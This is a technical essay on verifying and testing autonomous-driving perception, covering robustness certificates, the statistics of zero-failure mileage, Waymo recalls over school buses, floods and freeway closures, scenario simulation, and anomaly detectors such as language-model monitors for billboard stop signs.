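Car companies rarely publish the sizes of their networks, so any comparison is rough. One reference point is PilotNet, a well-known design for steering from camera images. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained a PilotNet-type network with about 107,000 ReLU units. Competition tools can verify some properties of networks that size.

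Modern driving systems also contain much larger models than the competition's transformers, which had two or three layers. Waymo, for example, uses a vision-language model for complicated scenes, and such models often have billions of parameters. Most of the competition's images were tiny compared with a camera frame.

Another obstacle is that training a network to make its robustness easier to prove tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a tool proved it robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, and 57.2% accuracy is too low for reading road signs in a car.

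### Certifying a position instead of a label

A planner usually needs positions as well as labels. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, studied a system that estimates the pose of a parked aeroplane (its position and orientation relative to the camera). For each of 23 keypoints on the aircraft, a network outputs a heatmap, a grid of scores whose peak marks the keypoint's likely location. A geometric algorithm then calculates the pose from the 23 locations.

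The verification started from the largest acceptable pose error, which was 10 degrees around each axis, 4 m along two axes and 20 m along the third. A linear approximation of the geometric algorithm converted this into a limit on each keypoint's error in pixels. The verifier then had to prove that every heatmap's peak stayed within its limit.

The input sets were more realistic than random pixel noise. A semantic perturbation is a change with a recognisable cause, such as a vehicle driving past. Luo and colleagues pasted pictures of airport staff and vehicles into a photograph x₀ to make altered versions x₁ to x_m. The set X contained all their weighted averages:

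x = a₀x₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_m x_m, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

With four altered versions and no pasted object touching the aircraft, the method verified 55% of cases, taking 73 seconds per case on average. When the objects overlapped the aircraft, it verified 28%, taking 109 seconds per case. For a network with 12 million parameters, the method verified 94% of cases but took 26 minutes for each. In that test, each altered version had a small block of random pixels over a keypoint, and the pose limits were 50% larger.

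Many of the unverified cases were probably robust, because separate limits for each keypoint reject harmless errors. Suppose the pose depends only on the difference between two keypoint errors, and that this difference must be at most 2 pixels. Separate limits that guarantee this can allow each keypoint an error of only 1 pixel. If both keypoints move 5 pixels in the same direction, the difference is zero and the pose is unaffected, but both errors exceed their limits. Luo and colleagues sampled acceptable pose errors at random and found that only about 3 in 100,000 satisfied all the separate limits.

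*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) replaces the separate limits with a joint one. Its method searches the possible heatmaps for a set of peaks that breaks the joint limit, and the network is robust if no such set exists. The table compares the two methods using four altered versions of each photograph. In the last column, a photograph passes if all 100 random blends meet the limit.

| Largest pose error allowed | Pasted objects | Separate limits | Joint limit | Passed random tests |
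|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | Beside the aircraft | 53.0% (22 s) | 97.0% (36 s) | 100% |
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | Over the aircraft | 31.0% (66 s) | 51.6% (231 s) | 100% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | Beside the aircraft | 0% (35 s) | 62.1% (29 s) | 99.5% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | Beside the aircraft | 0% (39 s) | 7.2% (19 s) | 90.7% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | Over the aircraft | 0% (104 s) | 1.9% (151 s) | 67.9% |

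The joint limit is a large improvement, but the best results allow an error of 4 m, which is wider than a motorway lane and too large for a guarantee to be useful in traffic. At one-tenth of the original tolerance, which is closer to what a car needs, the method verified at most 7% of photographs when four objects were added. The true share of robust photographs lies between the last two columns, and Luo and Liu attribute the gap to slack in the bounds.

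These proofs also cover only the keypoints. The step from keypoints to pose relies on the linear approximation, which Luo and colleagues checked by sampling. At the original tolerance, 99.9% of the extreme keypoint errors they tried gave an acceptable pose.

### Moving the camera

Averaging a photograph that contains a van with one that doesn't makes the van half transparent. Averaging two photographs with the van in different places produces two half-transparent vans, and no weighting produces one solid van between the two positions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sets don't cover movement of the object or the camera.

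*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) defines a set that does cover camera movement, for flat objects such as traffic signs. A homography is a formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. For every pixel in the new view, it gives where in the original photograph that pixel gets its colour. In the paper's example, one pixel goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through 10 degrees.

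The verifier needs bounds on that pixel's value over the whole turn. The method calculates the value at several angles and fits straight lines to the results. It then uses a limit on how fast the value can change to move the lines outwards until they also bound the value between those angles. For example, if a brightness is 0.5 at both 3 and 4 degrees and can change by at most 0.1 per degree, it can't exceed 0.55 in between.

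Before the bounds add slack, the set contains only views that a camera could record, provided that the surface is flat, the lens is known and nothing blocks the view. Durand and colleagues found that some of the competition's networks were systematically weak against such changes of viewpoint.

### Steering in conditions that nobody drove

Ghalan and colleagues applied blended images to driving. In the CARLA simulator, they trained networks to steer a car at a constant 20 mph (8.94 m/s) using one front camera. The routes were a highway loop and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends.

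Larger networks are harder to verify, so the researchers trained a large "teacher" network, then trained smaller "students" to imitate it, and verified only the students. For each road, one student learned from clear images alone and another from clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. The highway students had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units, and the arterial students had 50,944 and 101,888.

At points along each route, the simulator produced a clear image and a degraded image from exactly the same camera position. The verified set contains every blend of the two:

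x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier therefore has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of s into 16 parts and bounded each part separately, using the same case splitting as in the small example.

They also needed to know how much steering error was too much. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m on each side. If a car with wheelbase L holds a constant steering error Δ for T seconds at speed v, it drifts sideways by approximately:

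drift = v²T²Δ / 2L

With L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, a drift of 0.668 m corresponds to a steering error of about 0.84 degrees.

T, which Ghalan and colleagues call the reaction horizon, represents how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. They fitted T to the highway laps, using the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane, and kept the same value for the arterial.

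The verifier compares the network's steering on each blended image with its steering on the clear image, and averages the difference over the lap. It certifies the network if this average stays within 0.84 degrees for every combination of blending strengths, where the strength s can differ at each point. The arterial lap had 133 points, so trying ten strengths at each would take 10^133 drives, while the verifier's calculation took a few minutes.

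| Road | Training images | Condition | Simulated laps | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night, low sun | Left lane | No |
| Highway | All four conditions | Fog, night, low sun | Stayed in lane | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog, night, low sun | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | Yes |
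| Arterial | All four conditions | Fog, night | Stayed in lane | No |

The certificates match the driving results in every highway case, but Ghalan and colleagues had fitted T on that road. The arterial is a fairer test, and the certificates match the results there in four of six cases.

In the two mismatches, Ghalan and colleagues found strengths, varying from point to point, that pushed the average error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. No single strength did so. The mismatches therefore did not come simply from a loose bound. For a real car to exceed the limit in fog, the fog would have to thicken and thin in just the wrong pattern, which seems unlikely.

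The student trained only on clear images left the lane on every full-strength lap of the arterial, although its average error there was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. The error exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay "between the test cases". The verifier was right to refuse the certificates, but errors at intermediate strengths don't explain why the student left the lane at full strength.

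The averaging is a likelier explanation. A car that holds the maximum error for 1.85 s travels only about 17 m, and a large error in one bend can put it out of its lane while barely changing the average for the lap. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried using the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well.

The certificates also depend on T. The highway verdicts hold if T changes by a factor of up to 1.7, but some arterial figures are more sensitive. The error relative to the limit grows with T², so if T were 1.8 s, the figure of 1.01 would drop to 0.96. At 1.5 s, a typical driver's reaction time to a surprise, the figures of 1.18 and 1.21 would both fall to about 0.8.

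The bound on average steering is therefore a formal guarantee for the blended images, while its connection to staying in the lane is empirical.

### Could a camera record a blended image?

Blends are accurate for some changes, such as a uniform shift in brightness, but less accurate for fog. In the standard model, the share of an object's light that gets through fog falls exponentially with distance, and grey light scattered by the fog replaces the rest. Suppose dense fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 10% from a distant one. Fog half as dense would let through √0.9 ≈ 95% and √0.1 ≈ 32%. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images gives 95% and 55%, so the distant marking is much too visible. Setting s to 0.76 corrects the distant marking but makes the nearby one slightly too faint, at 92%.

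Sunlight causes a similar problem. Blending two images with different sun positions produces both sets of shadows at partial strength, instead of the shadows from a sun halfway between them.

Unrealistic images in the set do not invalidate a certificate, although they make it harder to obtain. Missing images matter more, because a certificate for the blends doesn't cover real fog of half the density. That fog may look similar to a blend, which is weak reassurance because the network can react differently to similar images. Ghalan and colleagues also generated fog from a formula, and the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, although the images matched quite well. They have not yet tested the intermediate failures by driving in the simulator.

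### Outside the verified set

None of the steering certificates covers a deer on the road, because an image of that scene is not a blend of a clear empty road and a foggy one. Engineers could add a picture of a deer to the set, as Luo and colleagues did with airport vehicles. The proof would then cover that deer in that place, at various degrees of transparency, but not the same deer a metre to the left.

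An object's meaning can change without any change in its appearance. Durand and colleagues list both billboards and traffic signs as flat objects that suit their method. For the stop sign on a billboard, a proof could show only that the network keeps reporting a stop sign as the camera turns.

The network's answer for the original image may also be wrong. In the competition's figures for changes of 2/255, the network mislabelled 16.5% of the original test images. Researchers can exclude these because they know the correct labels, but a car has only the network's answer to compare with. Ghalan and colleagues likewise compare each network's steering with its own steering in clear conditions. A network that always steered straight ahead, whatever the camera showed, would therefore be certified every time, and only a driving test would reveal that it can't follow a bend.

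## What road miles and simulated scenarios can establish

The basic result of a driving test is a count of failures over some distance. A count of zero doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

### Zero failures in n miles

Suppose failures happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

For an upper limit with 95% confidence, we need the rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the limit is:

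λ ≤ 3 / n, approximately

At any higher rate, a run this clean would happen less than one time in 20.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to US road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that automated cars do no worse would take 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

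A test that allows for some failures takes longer still. Ghalan and colleagues cite 6.62 billion test kilometres for a motorway with one fatal accident every 662 million km. Over that distance, a system as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have ten fatal accidents on average, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A developer who saw four could therefore reasonably claim an improvement, but a system that was twice as safe as ordinary traffic would have four or fewer only 44% of the time.

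The same rule applies to a single kind of anomaly. By the end of 2025, Waymo's fleet had driven about 170 million miles without a human driver. If no car had mistaken a traffic light carried on a truck for a working one in all those miles, the rate of that mistake would be at most about 3 per 170 million miles, or one per 57 million miles. Waymo said its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, so at that upper limit it would still make the mistake about every 14 weeks.

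### When old miles stop counting

The calculation assumes that the software and the mix of roads stay the same and that failures are independent. Waymo's history shows how each assumption can be wrong.

In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA, the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. None of the miles driven before the release tested it. A week of driving the new release without a failure would have established only an upper bound of one failure per 670,000 miles.

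In this case, the fault involved an older feature that had behaved acceptably until engineers changed a different part of the system. A developer therefore can't assume that miles driven on earlier software still count for the parts that haven't changed.

Where the miles were driven also matters. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so its mileage can't establish a useful upper limit on the error rate in snow.

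Failures can also come in groups, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five Waymo cars driving past ramp-closure signs into Phoenix construction zones on 19 April 2026, and seven entering closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If seven cars can enter the same closure, the rule of three limits the rate of such closures, and the upper limit on the rate of entries is seven times higher. After 170 million miles without an entry, that limit would be one entry per 8 million miles instead of one per 57 million.

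Waymo updated the software in June, but the entries continued. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 more from 1 October onward, including three on 9 November, three days after Waymo restricted operations to reduce exposure to closures. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving across its markets.

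Someone also has to notice the failures. A crash usually leads to a report, but a car that slows briefly for a billboard on an empty road may leave only an odd log entry.

### Why rare anomalies are harder than crash totals

A crash total counts crashes from every cause, including causes no one anticipated. Waymo's data to June 2026 contain about 180 crashes with a reported injury, enough to estimate the rate of such crashes to within about 15%. Splitting them by cause would leave very few for most kinds of misread scene, and none for many.

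Checking each kind separately can also be misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of misleading scene, and each occurs once per 57 million miles. About 50 of them will be missing by chance from a record of 170 million miles. Each of those 50 will seem very rare, but together they occur about once every 1.1 million miles.

Counting encounters instead of miles is often helpful. If the fleet passes a stop sign on a billboard once per million miles, 170 million miles contain only 170 tests. A perfect record limits the probability of failure to 3 / 170, or about 1.8% per billboard. This is the same evidence as a limit of one failure per 57 million miles, but it sounds much less reassuring and is more useful when the company moves to a new city. If that city has ten times as many such billboards, the limit on failures per mile becomes ten times higher.

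### Kinds that nobody has logged

A developer can use a log of anomalies to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Suppose the log contains 10,000 anomalies, and 2,000 of them are the only example of their kind. If we remove one anomaly at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 9,999 include none of its kind. The next anomaly on the road therefore has about a 20% chance of being a new kind. This is called the Good-Turing estimate.

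The answer depends on how the developer defines a kind of scene. "Furniture on the road" may appear 50 times in the log and "green sofa lying on its side" only once. The most useful definition would group scenes that the software handles the same way, but the developer may not know which scenes those are.

Collecting more data lowers the chance that the next anomaly is of a new kind, though perhaps slowly. If the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of logged anomalies, that chance falls from 20% at 10,000 anomalies to 2% only at a million.

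Developers often improve an autonomous driving system by driving until something surprises it, fixing the problem and driving on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this method may stop working before the system is safe enough if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them come from a huge number of very rare kinds.

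Two hypothetical fleets that each drive 100 million miles and meet a surprise once per million miles would each meet about 100 surprises.

- The first fleet's surprises come from 10 equally common kinds. It will almost certainly meet all 10, and fixing them removes the problem.
- The second fleet's surprises come from 100,000 equally common kinds. Nearly all of the 100 it meets will be different, and fixing every one reduces the rate of surprises by only 0.1%.

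The argument is about how often surprises happen, however, and many rare kinds may together carry little risk, because a car can often cope with something it has never seen by slowing down or steering around it. Suppose a car meets an anomaly every 100,000 miles and 20% of anomalies are new kinds. If the car mishandles 5% of the new ones and 1% of those mistakes injure someone, new kinds cause one injury crash per billion miles, which is very few compared with Waymo's overall rate of about 670 per billion. But if the car mishandles half of the new ones and a fifth of those mistakes injure someone, new kinds cause 200 injury crashes per billion miles.

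Koopman's argument about the limits of fixing surprises one by one seems right, but it doesn't establish that the remaining risk is large. A log of anomalies can't establish whether it is either, because it doesn't show how the car will handle kinds of anomalies it hasn't encountered. Crash totals are a better check because they include harm from rare scenes that nobody has identified.

### Waymo's crash record

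Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human crash rates used for comparison come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most.

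| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For the last row, Waymo raised the human crash rate because it assumed that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the difference would still be about 74%.

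The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

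Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* makes a weak objection, that the study compares a handful of Waymo crashes with millions of human ones. The 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles give a 95% range of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate of 4.06. A larger sample of human crashes would barely change that.

Other criticisms of Waymo's comparison with human drivers are more serious. IIHS researchers had to judge which of 736 reported crashes a person would have told the police about, and they kept only 22%. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers, and the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that catastrophic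 crashes are rare. Some differences could instead count against Waymo. For example, its comparison doesn't adjust for the higher risk of driving late at night.

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on similar streets. It also gives some support to the reply to Koopman, because injuries from misread scenes of all kinds have not cancelled that advantage.

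Waymo's crash figures don't measure how often its cars misread a scene. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the school-bus fault, but none involved a collision, so they would not appear in the figures. Waymo's method also excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car. If a Waymo braked for a stop sign on a billboard and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count.

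If a following car hit the Waymo, the totals would include the collision as a front-to-rear crash. Injury crashes in this category are 48% lower for Waymo, a much smaller advantage than the 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. Needless braking could be part of the reason, but so could human drivers following too closely, and the totals can't show how much each contributes.

### Testing encounters in simulation

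Scenario-based testing avoids waiting for rare events. Engineers choose a type of scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, vary its details, and run it thousands of times in simulation. In simplified form, the results combine into an overall failure rate:

failures per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_m p_m

Here f_i is how often the car meets scenario i per mile, and p_i is the probability that it fails in that scenario. Simulation can estimate each p_i, but the frequencies have to come from real roads. The sum omits any scenario that nobody listed, however dangerous it is.

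Simulation can save billions of miles of driving. If a car passes 10,000 simulated billboards without mistaking a pictured stop sign for a real one, the probability of failure is at most about 0.03% per billboard. With one billboard per million miles, that means at most one failure per 3.3 billion miles. Showing this on the road would take 10 billion miles without such a failure. But the limit applies only to billboards like the simulated ones, and only if simulated camera images affect the network in the same way as real ones.

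Some combinations of conditions are so rare that most simulated drives won't include them. Importance sampling makes the rare condition more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for this. For example, suppose blinding glare affects one drive in 1,000, and the car fails in 10% of those drives. A random set of 1,000 simulated drives would contain about one with glare and probably no failures. If engineers put glare in half the drives, they should see about 50 failures. They then give each failure a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, because glare was 500 times too common. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

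This works only if engineers know how common glare is and their altered set of drives includes every way the car can fail. If the car also fails on wet cobbles and the set contains none, the estimate will be too low, and engineers won't be able to tell from the results.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification tools look for a failure directly, without trying to estimate how often it happens. VerifAI, which Tommaso Dreossi, Daniel Fremont and colleagues published in 2019, is a well-known example from the University of California, Berkeley. A typical search goes like this:

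1. An engineer describes a family of scenes using features that a person would recognise, such as the position of a parked van or the time of day, and sets a range for each feature.
2. The tool picks a value for each feature, and a simulator runs the drive.
3. A monitor checks the drive against a formal specification and gives it a score. For "always stay more than 2 m from other vehicles", the score is the smallest distance minus 2 m, so a negative score is a failure.
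4. The tool uses the scores so far to choose the next scene.

If moving the van closer to a junction cuts the score from 6 m to 3 m and then to 1 m, the search should keep moving it that way. In a few dozen runs, it may find a collision that thousands of random runs would miss.

A search for misread signs has less information to guide it. The car either stops for the billboard or drives past it, so engineers may not be able to tell from a hundred successful drives which picture came closest to causing a mistake. They can use the detector's confidence as the score, but only if the system exposes it.

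### Realism and the choice of scenarios

Simulators can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. In the steering experiments by Ghalan and colleagues, low sun was the strongest disturbance on the arterial road because the terrain put the whole road in shadow and the simulated car's headlights were off. The simulator, CARLA, switched them on only when the sun was below the horizon. A real driver might well have turned them on earlier, so part of the "low sun" result may come from CARLA's headlight rule.

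CARLA also runs on a game engine designed for smooth graphics, so Ghalan and colleagues had to fix the length of each time step, match every steering command to the right step and turn off background texture loading to make laps repeatable. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that their method couldn't represent.

A more serious problem is a real failure that the simulator can't reproduce, because it leaves the test record clean.

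Developers still have to choose which scenarios to test, however good the graphics are. They often search driving logs for difficult moments using simple rules, such as flagging any braking harder than 5 m/s². *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) points out that these rules miss illegal or strange manoeuvres that involve no hard braking. It instead uses a model of normal human driving, trained on a Waymo dataset, to flag unlikely paths. The model scored 0.766 at picking out a set of safety-critical events, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it also found vehicles crossing lane boundaries.

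A billboard could escape both methods. Human drivers pass a picture of a stop sign without reacting, so the recorded path looks completely ordinary.

Other scenes become obvious only after they happen. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall concerning manual traffic control after a collision described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. An engineer testing hand signals might well not think to hide the officer halfway through.

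### Water on a 40 mph road

The 2026 flood recall of 3,791 vehicles followed an incident in San Antonio. On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo also submitted, the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek, and that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater earlier that month.

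The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it could detect water. Exposing the fault required a scenario with impassable water on a fast road and a check that the car stopped. The section on the cause is blank in the recall report. Engineers may have made the cars less likely to stop on fast roads, where another vehicle may hit them from behind.

Waymo tightened its weather restrictions on the day of the incident and changed its maps to keep cars away from flood-prone roads. NHTSA's 11 May letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the permanent remedy as still under development.

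Later that month, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters issued a flash-flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one passenger's Waymo got stuck in water three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said the storm was rapid and unpredicted, that official alerts were only one of its inputs, and that it would use the event to improve detection. It did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

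Miles driven under these restrictions can show that the restrictions keep cars out of floods. Those miles are poor evidence that the cars can handle a flood, because the restrictions are meant to prevent such encounters.

### School buses after the software fix

The school-bus fault came from two conflicting aims. Drivers must wait when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

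Waymo's engineers noticed an increase in illegal school bus passes, found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, but that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 24 November, Topka, an NHTSA official, asked Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented and whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

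One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A simulation that ended when the car stopped would have counted this as a success.

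Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus, so "better than human drivers" may be a low standard here.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The query concerns 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, and the query is not itself a finding that the fix failed.

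Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This deserves some weight. The 12 citations in the recall report came over about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The fleet probably drove around 80 million miles from April to early November 2026, leaving out the summer holiday. It would have received more than 60 citations at the old rate.

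Both statements can be true, because many of the incidents after the fix could have happened before the end of March. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, and the first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. Citations would also fall if Waymo's cars now spend less time near schools, even if the software is no better at waiting for school buses.

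## How well anomaly detectors and vision-language models find unusual scenes

Traffic citations and crash reports reveal a misread scene only after a car has acted on it. A runtime monitor checks during the drive whether another component is reliable, so a good one might raise an alarm about a billboard that shows a stop sign before the car brakes for it. Most monitors give each image a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

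### How detectors score a scene

The simplest detectors use the perception network's own output. A classifier gives each label j a score f_j, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(f_c) / Σ e^(f_j)

If the largest share is small, the network is unsure. An energy score uses the same outputs but keeps their overall size:

E = −log Σ e^(f_j)

Suppose a network with three labels gives a real stop sign scores of 12, 4 and 4, and gives an unfamiliar object scores of 8, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the top label 99.9% in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The energies are about −12 and −8, so a threshold of −10 separates them. Neither method works if the network gives an unfamiliar input high scores. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that networks can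 be wrong with high confidence, so their output scores can't serve as failure detectors without further work.

Other detectors use features, the numbers that the network computes before it assigns a label. They record the features of ordinary driving scenes and measure how far a new image's features are from them. The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the feature's usual spread. If a feature averages 5, a value of 8 is three standard deviations away when the standard deviation is 1, but only one when it is 3.

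Reconstruction methods train a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild images of ordinary roads. The network tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects, such as a sofa, badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images is used as the anomaly score.

Anomaly segmentation scores how unusual each pixel is, so it also shows where the unusual object is. Many of these methods train on objects from other datasets as examples of anomalies. He, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* that the results depend on how well those examples suit the task.

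All of these methods can fail to flag the billboard, because its picture of a stop sign produces confident outputs and familiar features, and an autoencoder may reconstruct it well. Engineers can instead show the scene to a vision-language model and ask whether anything is out of place.

### What the metrics hide

The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of anomalies that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal scenes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged scenes that are anomalies. AUROC, the ranking measure from the learnability results, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal scene, so guessing gives 0.5.

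A detector can't be judged by its true positive rate or its false positive rate alone, because it can get a perfect true positive rate by flagging every frame and a perfect false positive rate by flagging none. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, whether driving scenes contained anything dangerous or unusual. The model flagged all 220 frames that contained an anomaly, but also all 80 that didn't.

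AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a car has to use a single threshold. Suppose every anomaly scores above 99% of normal scenes and below the other 1%. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to detect an anomaly also flags at least 1% of normal scenes.

### One anomaly in 10,000 scenes

That 1% matters because anomalies are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million scenes:

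- 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

The detector raises 10,089 alarms, about 112 for each real anomaly it finds, so its precision is 0.9%. On a benchmark where half the scenes are anomalous, its precision would be 98.9%.

If each scene lasts ten seconds, a car that stopped at every alarm would make a needless stop about every 17 minutes. To have only one false alarm for each correct one, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

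Engineers can require two alarms in a row before the car reacts. But successive images are nearly identical, so an odd-looking tree that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. The requirement would cut a 1% false positive rate to 0.01% only if errors in successive images were independent.

### Billboards and trucks in simulation

In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues introduced language models as monitors for semantic anomalies. In the CARLA simulator, they built 16 scenes with a stop sign on a billboard or poster, 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 with a strange object such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. Another 20 scenes had ordinary stop signs and traffic lights.

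The simulated car followed a fixed set of rules. If its object detector found a stop sign, the car stopped at the nearest point on its route. The anomalies made it stop in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions and the freeway.

The monitor worked in three steps, twice a second:

1. A second object detector, OWL-ViT, compared the camera image with a long list of phrases that paired objects with settings, such as "on a billboard" or "near the road".
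2. The software put the matching phrases into a prompt.
3. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model that received only text, reasoned through the list and judged whether anything in it might confuse the car.

Elhafsi and colleagues compared this with two older kinds of detector. One, SCOD, estimates how uncertain an object detector is about its output, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance.

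| | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards found | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Carried traffic lights found | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange objects found | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 7% | 21% |

The older methods did poorly on billboards, as expected from how they work. SCOD did better on traffic lights because the car's perception often missed the simulated truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, so many of these scenes also contained an ordinary perception error.

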